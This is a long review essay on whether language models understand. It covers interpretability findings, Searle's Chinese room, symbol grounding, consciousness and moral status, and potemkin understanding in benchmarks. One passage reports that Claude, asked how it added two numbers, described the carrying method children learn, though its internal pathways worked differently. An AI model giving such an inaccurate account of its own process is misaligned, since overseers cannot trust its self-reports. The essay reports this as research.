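Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It derives many facts from one true principle, including facts about cases the network has never seen. A sceptic might answer that a pocket calculator also contains a general procedure for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. The network learned its procedure from examples, which is impressive, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But once trained, the circuit is about as limited as the calculator. It can't use what it has learned to subtract, check someone else's sum or explain why the answer wraps around.

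Beckmann and Queloz partly anticipate this by separating crystallised understanding, which is fixed by training, from fluid understanding, which finds a new principle when a new problem requires one. They claim only crystallised understanding for the addition network. They doubted that language models had fluid understanding because of poor results on the ARC puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since removed much of that reason for doubt.

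### How language models separate the unlikely from the impossible

Othello and modular addition are small, closed domains, and the networks that learned them were trained on nothing else. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a broader question, whether ordinary language models represent what can happen in the world. It used sentences describing events of four kinds. For example, someone chills a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense).

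Earlier studies judged models by the probability they assigned to each sentence, and concluded that the models could not reliably distinguish the impossible from the merely unlikely. But a sentence's probability depends on more than its plausibility, such as how common its words are. Lepori and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity instead. For each contrast, such as improbable versus impossible, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in that respect, subtracted the activity at the final full stop of one from that of the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction from one category to the other.

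They then tested the directions on sentences from other collections. The impossible events in the original set broke laws of physics, while those in a new set broke laws of biology, as when someone is about to be born with two wings. The new nonsense sentences also differed in type, such as "The laptop bought the teacher." In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability on every contrast, sometimes by a wide margin. The directions did worse in smaller models.

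The contrasts also appeared in a consistent order as models grew larger and as training went on. The contrast between nonsense and everything else appeared first. The contrast between the improbable and the impossible, which young children also find difficult, appeared last.

The directions even helped to predict disagreement among people. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, testing it each time on an event it had not seen. They did the same with sentence probability. These are some of the examples they give from Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters:

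| Someone is about to ... | Share of people who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Likelihood can't explain the distinction between impossible and inconceivable events. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people rated both kinds of event as having almost no chance of happening but could still tell them apart. In the language models, the internal direction that separated the two kinds correlated with how easily people could picture the event. This finding led Lepori and colleagues to suggest that people may use imagination to tell the two apart.

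Most of this evidence comes from reading the model's internal states rather than intervening on them. The researchers also used these directions to steer what models wrote, but they call that evidence preliminary. And a direction for "impossible" represents only the model's conclusion, so it doesn't show whether the model got there from something like a grasp of heat or from the kinds of text in which people chill drinks with fire. The study does show that a test of outputs can miss distinctions that a model has made internally.

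### Several mechanisms at once

Each finding so far has involved one feature, board or circuit, but large models are messier. For example, according to Anthropic research that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways at the same time to add 36 and 59. One uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate that the result is around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the result ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer Claude gives.

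If someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude didn't use that method, and its explanation presumably comes from the many texts that describe how people add. This matters when judging understanding partly by explanations, because in this case separate mechanisms produced the explanation and the answer, so neither is evidence of the other.

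Each of the pathways Claude uses for addition would be useless alone, but together they form a sound procedure. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so once the last digit is known to be 5, an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right answer. Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that a model doesn't understand something because part of its method is a heuristic, since the heuristic may be one component of a reliable whole. The warning is fair, but it makes it crucial to know which cases the method handles reliably, because stored associations may give good estimates for two-digit sums and bad ones for longer numbers.

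Other combinations of mechanisms work less well. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones by their form alone. But the models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions," because mechanisms that respond to content outweigh the one that responds to form. In another case, models almost always failed to balance brackets until researchers amplified the more reliable of their existing mechanisms, which raised their accuracy to nearly 100%.

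A model can also have several mechanisms for the same task. One team searched GPT-2, an early language model, for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that could do a task with everything else switched off. They repeated the search twenty times, with a penalty for reusing connections, and found several circuits with little overlap. So if a circuit known to be sound is inactive on some question, a researcher can't infer that the model is guessing, because another sound circuit may be producing the answer.

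Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony, after music and novels with many independent voices. They avoid Freeborn's word "fractured" because it suggests that the model was once unified. They concede that people are also complex inside, but someone who can do a thing can usually also explain it, predict it and spot mistakes in it, so it is reasonable to treat these abilities as signs of one understanding. In a language model, each ability may depend on different mechanisms.

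Their definition of understanding allows for this. A model understands what it is doing in a given case when "sound circuitry" produces its output. Sound circuitry is the features, connections and circuits that correspond to the parts of the domain that matter for the task and that would give reliably correct answers if they controlled the output. This circuitry must be present, be activated by the case, apply to the case correctly, and control the output. It may combine several pathways that are inadequate on their own, and it may differ from case to case. They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry controls what the model does.

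The distinction between depth and hold is useful because the two need different repairs. Vafa and colleagues had earlier trained a transformer on the turns of Manhattan taxi rides. It nearly always chose legal turns, but its routes implied a physically impossible street map, and it did badly when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that it was far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas now say that they have found an accurate map inside the network and traced the network's errors to a separate mechanism that marks the taxi's position too weakly on unusual routes. If so, the repair should improve how the network tracks the taxi's position rather than the map itself. Their study has yet to appear, so other researchers have not been able to check this.

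### From a structure to understanding

Suppose a team finds features for the Moon, the Sun and the height of the tide inside a language model, connected in a way that matches the physics. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, this shows only that promising circuitry is present, not yet that the model understands tides. The model might not use the circuitry, or might use it only for questions about spring tides and answer other questions with stock phrases. The preeclampsia experiment went further by showing that a structure controlled an answer, but only for one patient. To support a claim about a domain, researchers would have to repeat such experiments across a fair sample of it.

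A more basic objection is that a mechanism matters only for the abilities it gives a model. If two systems would answer every question alike and learn every new task equally fast, it is hard to see why it should matter which one contains a circular representation. On this view, the functional sense of "understand" is the real one, and a circuit is at most a reason to expect certain abilities. Queloz and Beckmann accept much of this. They want a concept that doctors can use to decide when to trust a model, and their definition of sound circuitry requires reliable answers, so a structure that mirrored a disease closely but gave bad diagnoses would not qualify.

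Ned Block's lookup table is the case against the objection. It could hold any sensible conversation, yet Block judged that it would understand none of it. Anyone who agrees with him has to hold that a model's internal mechanisms matter for their own sake. But no real model is such a table, and nobody can test a real model on every case. A defender of the functional sense therefore also has a reason to study the mechanisms, provided that the findings are a good guide to what the model can do.

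Vafa and colleagues doubt that a model's internal mechanisms reliably show how it will behave on new data, and results from the Othello networks support that doubt. Researchers had decoded the board, altered it and seen the moves change, which is about as much as one can expect from mechanistic evidence. Yet these networks did not readily use the board for other purposes. When they had only a few examples of a new task to learn from, they often treated different boards as the same. The addition network is a better argument for looking inside, because its circuit was visible before its answers improved. Even there, the mechanism adds little to what one can predict about the finished network, because anyone can test it on all 12,769 possible questions.

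The most convincing evidence would show that a model uses one structure in several tasks. Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) found something like this in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14 with the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 back to February. It uses the same neurons for sums with weekdays and hours. The model calculates this way even though it has circular representations of the 12 months and seven weekdays, which one would expect it to use instead.

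This satisfies much of what either side could ask for, because the structure is general, it produces the answers, and the model applies it to problems that look quite different. But text about months and weekdays is common, so the model probably saw all these kinds of problem in training. A stricter test would be to use a handful of examples to teach the model an invented calendar of, say, eleven months, then check whether its answers are right and whether they come from those 28 neurons.

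## Whether understanding requires contact with the world or consciousness

Some philosophers and linguists would deny that a language model understood tides even if it answered every question about them correctly, applied what it had learned to new problems, and did both with internal structures that matched the physics. Some think the model's words have no connection with the sea. Others think that understanding requires experience and that the model has none. If either group is right, a model could satisfy all three senses of "understand" and still lack something essential.

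### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he couldn't read, and rules in English for which Chinese shapes to send out when certain others came in. He didn't know that the papers coming in were stories and questions, or that the papers going out were answers. In time nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still didn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either.

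Searle's target was the work of Roger Schank, whose programs at Yale answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A program like Schank's could use general information about restaurants to answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Searle called the claim that such a program literally understands the story "strong AI". His argument doesn't depend on how Schank's programs worked, because the rules in the room could be those of any program. It is therefore broader than Block's argument, which uses a machine with one particular design, a lookup table, as a counterexample.

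*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the narrow argument like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle published a broader argument, which relies on a distinction between syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them) and semantics (what the symbols mean):

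1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore a program by itself is not enough for a mind.

The Chinese room is his support for the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics.

### The systems reply

Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, along with the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese. Its proponents grant that Searle himself understands no Chinese. They deny that "Searle could run that program" is true in the sense the narrow argument needs, because the system that runs the program is not Searle. In response to the broader argument, they deny that the room shows that syntax is insufficient for semantics.

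Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger".

Even if Searle memorises the program and still doesn't understand Chinese, something in him might. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if the person never could. The philosopher David Cole imagines asking the memorised program, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be about Searle. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone with a different biography, so Searle's own failure to understand them is not evidence either way.

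Searle also objected that the systems reply begs the question, because its only ground for saying that the system understands is that its answers are good. He was right that the reply gives no other reason to think the system understands. But he was the one claiming to have proved something, and the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system understands nothing.

Searle's picture of a man with a book of rules is misleading about scale. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs about two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 63,000 years per token. Many people still find it obvious that the man and his rules can't amount to a mind that understands Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's argument to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't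 consist of electromagnetic waves. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied to critics of this kind that being slow doesn't prevent a system from understanding. That seems right, but the Churchlands' comparison is still a reason to distrust intuitions about a process so unlike any that people have watched.

### The robot reply

Other critics agree that a computer in a closed room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot, with a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. They dispute none of the premises of the broader argument and accept its conclusion, which is only about programs by themselves. But they deny that the conclusion extends to a computer with the right connections to the world.

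Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more symbols. His response assumes that a sensor can supply only more syntax. The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected this assumption. He argued that a man shuffling papers in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, but that this doesn't show that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were.

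A third group of critics denies that programs are purely syntactic, at least once they are running, because a working computer is a physical system in which each state causes the next. David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic and syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle could answer that the crumbliness comes from the flour and butter. He thought that machines could understand, since brains are machines, but that they would need the brain's causal powers. He considered it an empirical question whether any other material has those powers, but he never specified them precisely enough for anyone to test a machine for them.

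The essay *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, from Nonzero, argues that language models have made the Chinese room obsolete because they connect words with meanings. It illustrates this with a map that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are. The rattlesnake, at (8, 3), is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$ from the scorpion, at (5, 2), and $\sqrt{2^2 + 7^2} \approx 7.3$ from the tiger, at (10, 10), so the two small, slow animals are closer together. A language model's vectors form such a map in thousands of dimensions, and the essay argues that the rules in Searle's room contained nothing like it.

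But Searle allowed the rules to be any program, including a language model. He could multiply all the model's vectors by hand without learning what a rattlesnake is. The model's organised map of how words relate to one another is more useful to defenders of the systems reply. It gives them a second reason, besides the system's good answers, to think that the system contains something like meaning.

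### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words to look up. Harnad proposed grounding a basic vocabulary in the ability to recognise things by sight, sound and touch, and defining the rest from it. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and will recognise the first one she sees. On this view, most words can be learned from other words, but some have to be learned through direct contact with the world.

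Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with only some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be no help, because it has no idea what "bear" and "sticks" refer to.

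They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Their argument then has this shape:

1. Learning what expressions mean requires learning which intents go with them, and intents are typically about things outside language.
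2. A system trained only on text receives expressions (form) without the intents.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to work out the intents.
4. Therefore a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that text doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out the intents behind it. The preceding premise only describes text-only training. People dispute the definition of meaning, but even if it is right, the conclusion doesn't follow if a learner can work out those intents from the text.

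In one sense the information is certainly insufficient, because no amount of text determines what every word refers to. If there were a second pair of islands that exactly mirrored the first, where "left" meant right and "right" meant left, the messages on the two cables would be identical, and the octopus couldn't know which pair it was listening to.

The claim that text carries too little information about the world to be of use is much stronger, and the evidence is against it. The octopus could still learn that left and right are opposites and that two left turns reverse one's direction. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), tested how much of this structure models pick up from text. They gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired words such as "left" with positions on a grid, written out as text. GPT-3 could then often apply related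 words, such as "right", that the examples had not covered. It seems to have learned most of the relations between these words from its training text, so a few examples were enough to connect them to the grid. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a simpler case. In 2023 the philosopher Thibaut Giraud asked a text-only model to draw a sheep using a simple graphics language, and it produced a recognisable one.

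The bear example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it suggests that a system trained on form will fail when something new happens. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, whose replies were useless, but later models give sensible advice about bears. Their success doesn't refute the thought experiment, because they were trained on many pages about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat. But it does mean that the octopus fails because it has seen too little text, so its failure can't show that no amount of text would be enough.

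Bender and Koller also imagine a system that learns from Java code without ever seeing the code run, and argue that it couldn't learn what the programs do. But real code often contains assertions, such as a line stating that the square of 3 must equal 9, and these reveal something about what expressions stand for. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and colleagues proved that assertions are enough to reproduce the relations of meaning between expressions in languages where each expression has the same value everywhere. When an expression's value can change with context, as the value of "here" does in English, there are languages for which no algorithm can do this. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how closely a learner could approximate the meanings in an actual language.

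### "Stochastic parrots"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper claimed that language models work "without any reference to meaning", but it relied mainly on the argument about form, so the phrase adds no new evidence. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this claim was only part of a broad critique of the scale of models, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like text. People have since come to use the phrase without that critique, as a general account of what models are. Someone can share the paper's worries about data and harm and still reject its view of meaning.

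### Meaning as a word's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022) that a word's meaning depends largely on how the concept behind it relates to other concepts, rather than mainly on a link between the word and a thing. Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics. It fits many words well. Nobody has seen a perpetual-motion machine, but people know what the phrase means because they know how it relates to energy, friction and fraud. If this view is right, a model could learn much of a word's meaning from text, and researchers would look for that meaning in the relations among the model's internal states.

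The blog post *Language Models and Meaning* objects that a text-only model can't have even this kind of meaning. "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true by definition, while "A scalpel is sharp" depends on the state of the scalpel. The post argues that both are just likely sequences of words to the model, so it can't tell which one is true by definition.

Text contains more clues to the difference than this suggests. People write about blunt scalpels that need replacing, but rarely about scalpels that aren't instruments. Lepori and colleagues found directions inside language models that separate impossible events from nonsensical ones, which suggests that models can pick up distinctions of roughly this kind. Many philosophers, following W. V. O. Quine, doubt that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of truth, so it would be odd to require a model to draw one.

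The mirror-image islands are a more serious difficulty. "Left" has exactly the same role in both languages but refers to opposite directions. So if reference is part of meaning, role can't be all there is to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference has a place in human language but deny that meaning in general depends on it.

### Reference inherited from human speakers

In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen compare ants that happen to leave tracks in the shape of a sentence about the mathematician Peano with a person who utters the same sentence. The tracks aren't about Peano, but the person's words are, even if he knows nothing about Peano, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Hilary Putnam had similarly argued that his word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech,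 because some people in his community could.

A model's training text has such a history. The people who wrote "the Moon" in it were referring to the Moon, so the model may also refer to the Moon when it uses those words. This would also solve the problem of the mirror-image islands, because a model that learned "left" from our text would mean left by it. Mandelkern and Linzen are cautious about whether models meet the remaining conditions, since a speaker may need to intend to use words as others do, and it is unclear whether a model has intentions.

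If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring to something requires very little. That weakens the grounding objection as a claim about reference, but it does much less to show that models understand. Someone who has only heard Peano's name can talk about him without understanding any of his mathematics. A model could likewise refer to tides and understand nothing about them, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim otherwise.

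### Functions acquired in training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023), look for the connection inside the model. They draw on a theory of representation based on biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system acquired or kept the state because it carried that information.

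Suppose a model has an internal state that varies with the phase of the Moon described in a text. Pre-training kept that state because it helped the model predict words, so perhaps its function is only to track what people write about the Moon. Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can give the state a function that involves the Moon itself. If raters reward accurate answers, training strengthens the state because it helps the model describe the Moon correctly.

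This account depends on what the raters reward. A rater who believes that the biggest tides come only at full moon will reward a model for agreeing. Training then strengthens whatever in the model tracks the rater's beliefs, whether or not they are true. The case for grounding is stronger when the reward depends on what happens in the world, as when engineers run the code that a model writes. It would be stronger still for a model trained to predict tide gauge readings. One attraction of the theory is that it makes grounding a matter of degree, which can differ between internal states.

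### Images, tools and feedback

Many current models also learn from pictures, so it is no longer true that their training supplies only form. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning if its data included more than form. Captioned photographs link words to things in the world, which a text-only model's data does not do. A photograph of an apple exists partly because an apple reflected light into a camera, and a model that has learned from enough such photographs can, in Nonzero's phrase, "know an apple if it met one on the street".

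Tools give a model another kind of connection to the world. A model that can query a tide gauge doesn't have to rely on what people wrote about the tides last year. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected an existing language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Connecting the databases did not change the model's parameters. If the score shows understanding, some of that understanding belongs to the model and databases together, which raises the systems reply's question of what counts as the system.

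Feedback from the world can also correct a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A model that predicts high water at noon, checks a tide gauge and revises its method is testing its prediction against the actual tide. If later training also uses the results, they can give the model's internal states the kind of function that Mollo and Millière describe.

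Giving a model images, tools and feedback does not answer Searle's objection. A model receives a photograph as tokens, and Searle could process those tokens in his room without knowing that they came from a camera. Anyone who accepted his response to the robot reply should accept it here too. Mollo and Millière also deny that a camera or a body is sufficient, or even necessary, because they think a state's acquired function matters, not the channel through which the data arrived.

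How much contact a system needs also depends on the domain. Chess consists of its rules and positions, and a written record of the moves captures almost everything about a game. Much of contract law consists of texts, although a lawyer also has to know how people behave when they make and break agreements. Colours and tides exist apart from anything people write about them. The grounding objection is therefore weak against the claim that a text-only model understands chess, but much stronger if the claim is that it understands red.

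### Understanding as an experience

Harnad argued in later work that a robot could have all the right connections to the world and still lack the feeling of understanding. This objection is separate from the one about grounding. In a 2023 talk, summarised by Defays, Chalmers distinguished three senses of "understand". A person has explanatory understanding of something if she can explain it, and use-based understanding if she can use it appropriately, for example in reasoning. She has phenomenal understanding if she has the subjective experience of understanding it.

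Searle's 1980 argument concerned intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers. It did not explicitly address experience. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as a proof that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. The change does fit his later view that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious. The philosopher Terry Horgan goes further and thinks the real lesson of the room is that genuine intentionality requires experience.

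Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) gives one of the best reasons for connecting understanding with consciousness. In his example, a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listen to the same French news broadcast. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because only the Frenchman understands. There seems to be something it is like to understand a sentence as one hears it.

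It is less clear that this experience is part of understanding. An oceanographer still understands tides during dreamless sleep, so understanding a domain can't consist in having an experience at the time. Someone who thinks that understanding requires a conscious subject can reply that she could wake up and think about tides, whereas a model that was never conscious could not. This saves the requirement, but her knowledge and abilities, rather than her experience, now explain what she understands about tides.

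People can also feel that they understand something without having the ability. A man may be sure that he understands the tides and then predict one high tide a day on a coast that has two. We would say that he was wrong to think he understood them, but we wouldn't reject his sincere report of pain by pointing to his mistakes. In this respect, understanding is more like an ability, such as swimming, than a feeling, such as pain.

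The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem for the view that understanding requires consciousness. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If understanding requires experience, nobody could tell a zombie from a person who understands English, and natural selection couldn't have favoured understanding over its imitation. Understanding would then be very hard to detect, but this doesn't show that the view is false, since one could say the same about pain, which nearly everyone agrees is an experience.

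### Understanding as an ability without experience

Lin treats understanding as separable from experience. He credits language models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains but says they lack the embodied understanding that people have. Nonzero proposes to call a system's information processing "understanding" if it works in broadly the way that human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. This definition doesn't require the machine to have experience, but it uses people's experience to identify the relevant brain processes. It would be hard to apply because nobody yet knows enough about those processes to say how closely a model's processes resemble them.

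For most domains the ability view seems right. An engineer who wants to know whether a model understands bridge design doesn't need to know whether it feels anything. Domains about experience are the exception. Defays observes that understanding "slippery" partly involves having nearly fallen. Similarly, a model might predict who will get seasick, explain the role of the inner ear and recommend the right pills without knowing what seasickness is like. If knowing this is part of understanding seasickness, a system without experience can't fully understand it.

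A model's own answer is not good evidence of whether it understands, let alone whether it has experiences, because companies train models in how to talk about themselves. In 2024, ChatGPT told the Stanford entry's author that it understood English words, but later in the same exchange said it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". When Defays asked it in February 2026 whether it understood the text it generated, it said no.

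### Why understanding does not settle moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, so that harming it would wrong it and not only its owner. On a common view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences such as pleasure and pain, and not on what the being understands. It is wrong to torture a newborn baby or a mouse, though the baby understands nothing about contract law and the mouse never will. A system could also be expert in contract law without being sentient, and on this view its expertise wouldn't give it moral status.

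If understanding requires consciousness, exam results and working circuits cannot by themselves establish that a language model understands. They are evidence of understanding as an ability, and one would need separate evidence of consciousness before saying that the model understands at all. They are therefore not enough to support the argument that a model understands, so it is conscious, so it probably has moral status. That argument uses "understand" to mean an ability when citing the evidence, and to mean something that implies consciousness when drawing the conclusion.

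Some philosophers think that agency, the capacity to set and pursue one's own goals, could also give a being moral status, perhaps even without consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats agency as a separate possible route to moral status. Understanding matters more on this view, because a system can't pursue goals well without understanding something about its situation. Understanding is still not enough, since a system could understand the tides perfectly without having any goals.

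Understanding may also affect how a being can be harmed, if it can be harmed at all. A patient who understands what an operation involves can dread it the night before, while a dog on its way to the vet for the same operation may be happy.

Lin warns against inferring moral standing from a fluent style. The warning is sound, and it would also be a mistake to treat a model's failure to understand contract law as evidence that it can't suffer. Lin considers debates about AI rights premature and states flatly that current models have no conscious experience, but nobody has shown that they have none.

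## The comparison with human learners

If a student explains spring tides correctly, predicts a weak tide at half moon and finds the mistake in a classmate's answer, her teacher will say that she understands tides. Suppose a language model does all of this equally well. According to the parity argument, consistency requires the teacher to say the same of the model:

1. A student who gave these answers would count as understanding the subject.
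2. The model gives the same answers.
3. Two cases deserve the same verdict unless they differ in some relevant way.
4. The student and the model don't differ in any relevant way.
5. Therefore the model understands the subject.

Turing argued in much this way about thinking, but some recent versions of the argument use a standard from schools. An essay in the newsletter mvaleadvocate describes a video in which David Shapiro answers a software engineer's claim that AI understands nothing because it uses mathematics to predict the next word. Shapiro goes through Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify what they ask of students. Its six levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The essay claims that AI can do all six, citing examples such as hard mathematics problems and newly found security flaws. It adds that anyone who counts these abilities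 as understanding in students needs a good reason not to do the same for AI.

It is fair to ask for a reason to judge language models differently from students, and there is one. The level of a question in Bloom's taxonomy depends on what the learner has already seen. "Would a planet with two moons have spring tides?" requires analysis from a student who has studied only our Moon, but only memory from one who read the answer last week. An examiner rarely knows whether a language model has already seen the answer. The essay's evidence also covers several systems and subjects, while a teacher who says that a student understands tides is talking about one person and one subject.

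Sceptics prefer to compare the model with a student who crams. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that some students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard types of problem. If an exam can't distinguish these students from those who understand the subject, it can't show which kind of student the model resembles.

### Why a short exam tells a teacher so much

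An exam covers a tiny part of what a teacher could ask, but she still learns a lot about the student from it. One reason is that people who have one ability usually have related ones. Someone who can explain how a bicycle's gears work can usually also choose the right gear, notice when the chain is slipping and predict what a bigger cog would do. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that internal coordination, outside support or both have made people reliable in this way.

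Some writers compare a language model to a jury that is replaced every morning. Each new panel reads some of the earlier panels' notes and adds its own. An excellent note from one juror doesn't show that the others weighed the evidence well.

The other reason is that people make mistakes in regular ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly, write bad haiku and reject good ones. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow $2^{20}$ patterns of answers, or about a million. If people's beliefs about haiku produce only eight of those patterns, three well-chosen questions can be enough to tell which belief a person holds.

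### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, developed this idea into a formal account of when an exam works. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of items such that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

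$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

A person who answers every keystone item correctly must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers those items correctly but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

The paper concludes that exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Its formal result is a little weaker: an exam is valid if models and people have the same set of interpretations. The exam would also work if models had their own misunderstandings, provided that each one led to a wrong answer. Whether it works is therefore a factual question, which the team tested.

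They used 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone was a correct definition. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, which gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then had to do three things:

- **Classify:** decide whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
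- **Generate:** produce an example under constraints, such as one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change an example so that it does or doesn't fit, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these answers that were wrong. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the paper doubles the share, so that 1 means no better than chance. The table undoes the doubling and gives plain error rates for four of the models and for all seven together:

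| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The LessWrong post objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The doubling does make them harder to read, but the post then halves all three columns. The paper doubled only the first, so the failure rates for generating and editing really were about 40%.

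### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail these tasks because it has a slightly wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models each write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether each one was an instance of the concept. The answers contradicted the model's original labels about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

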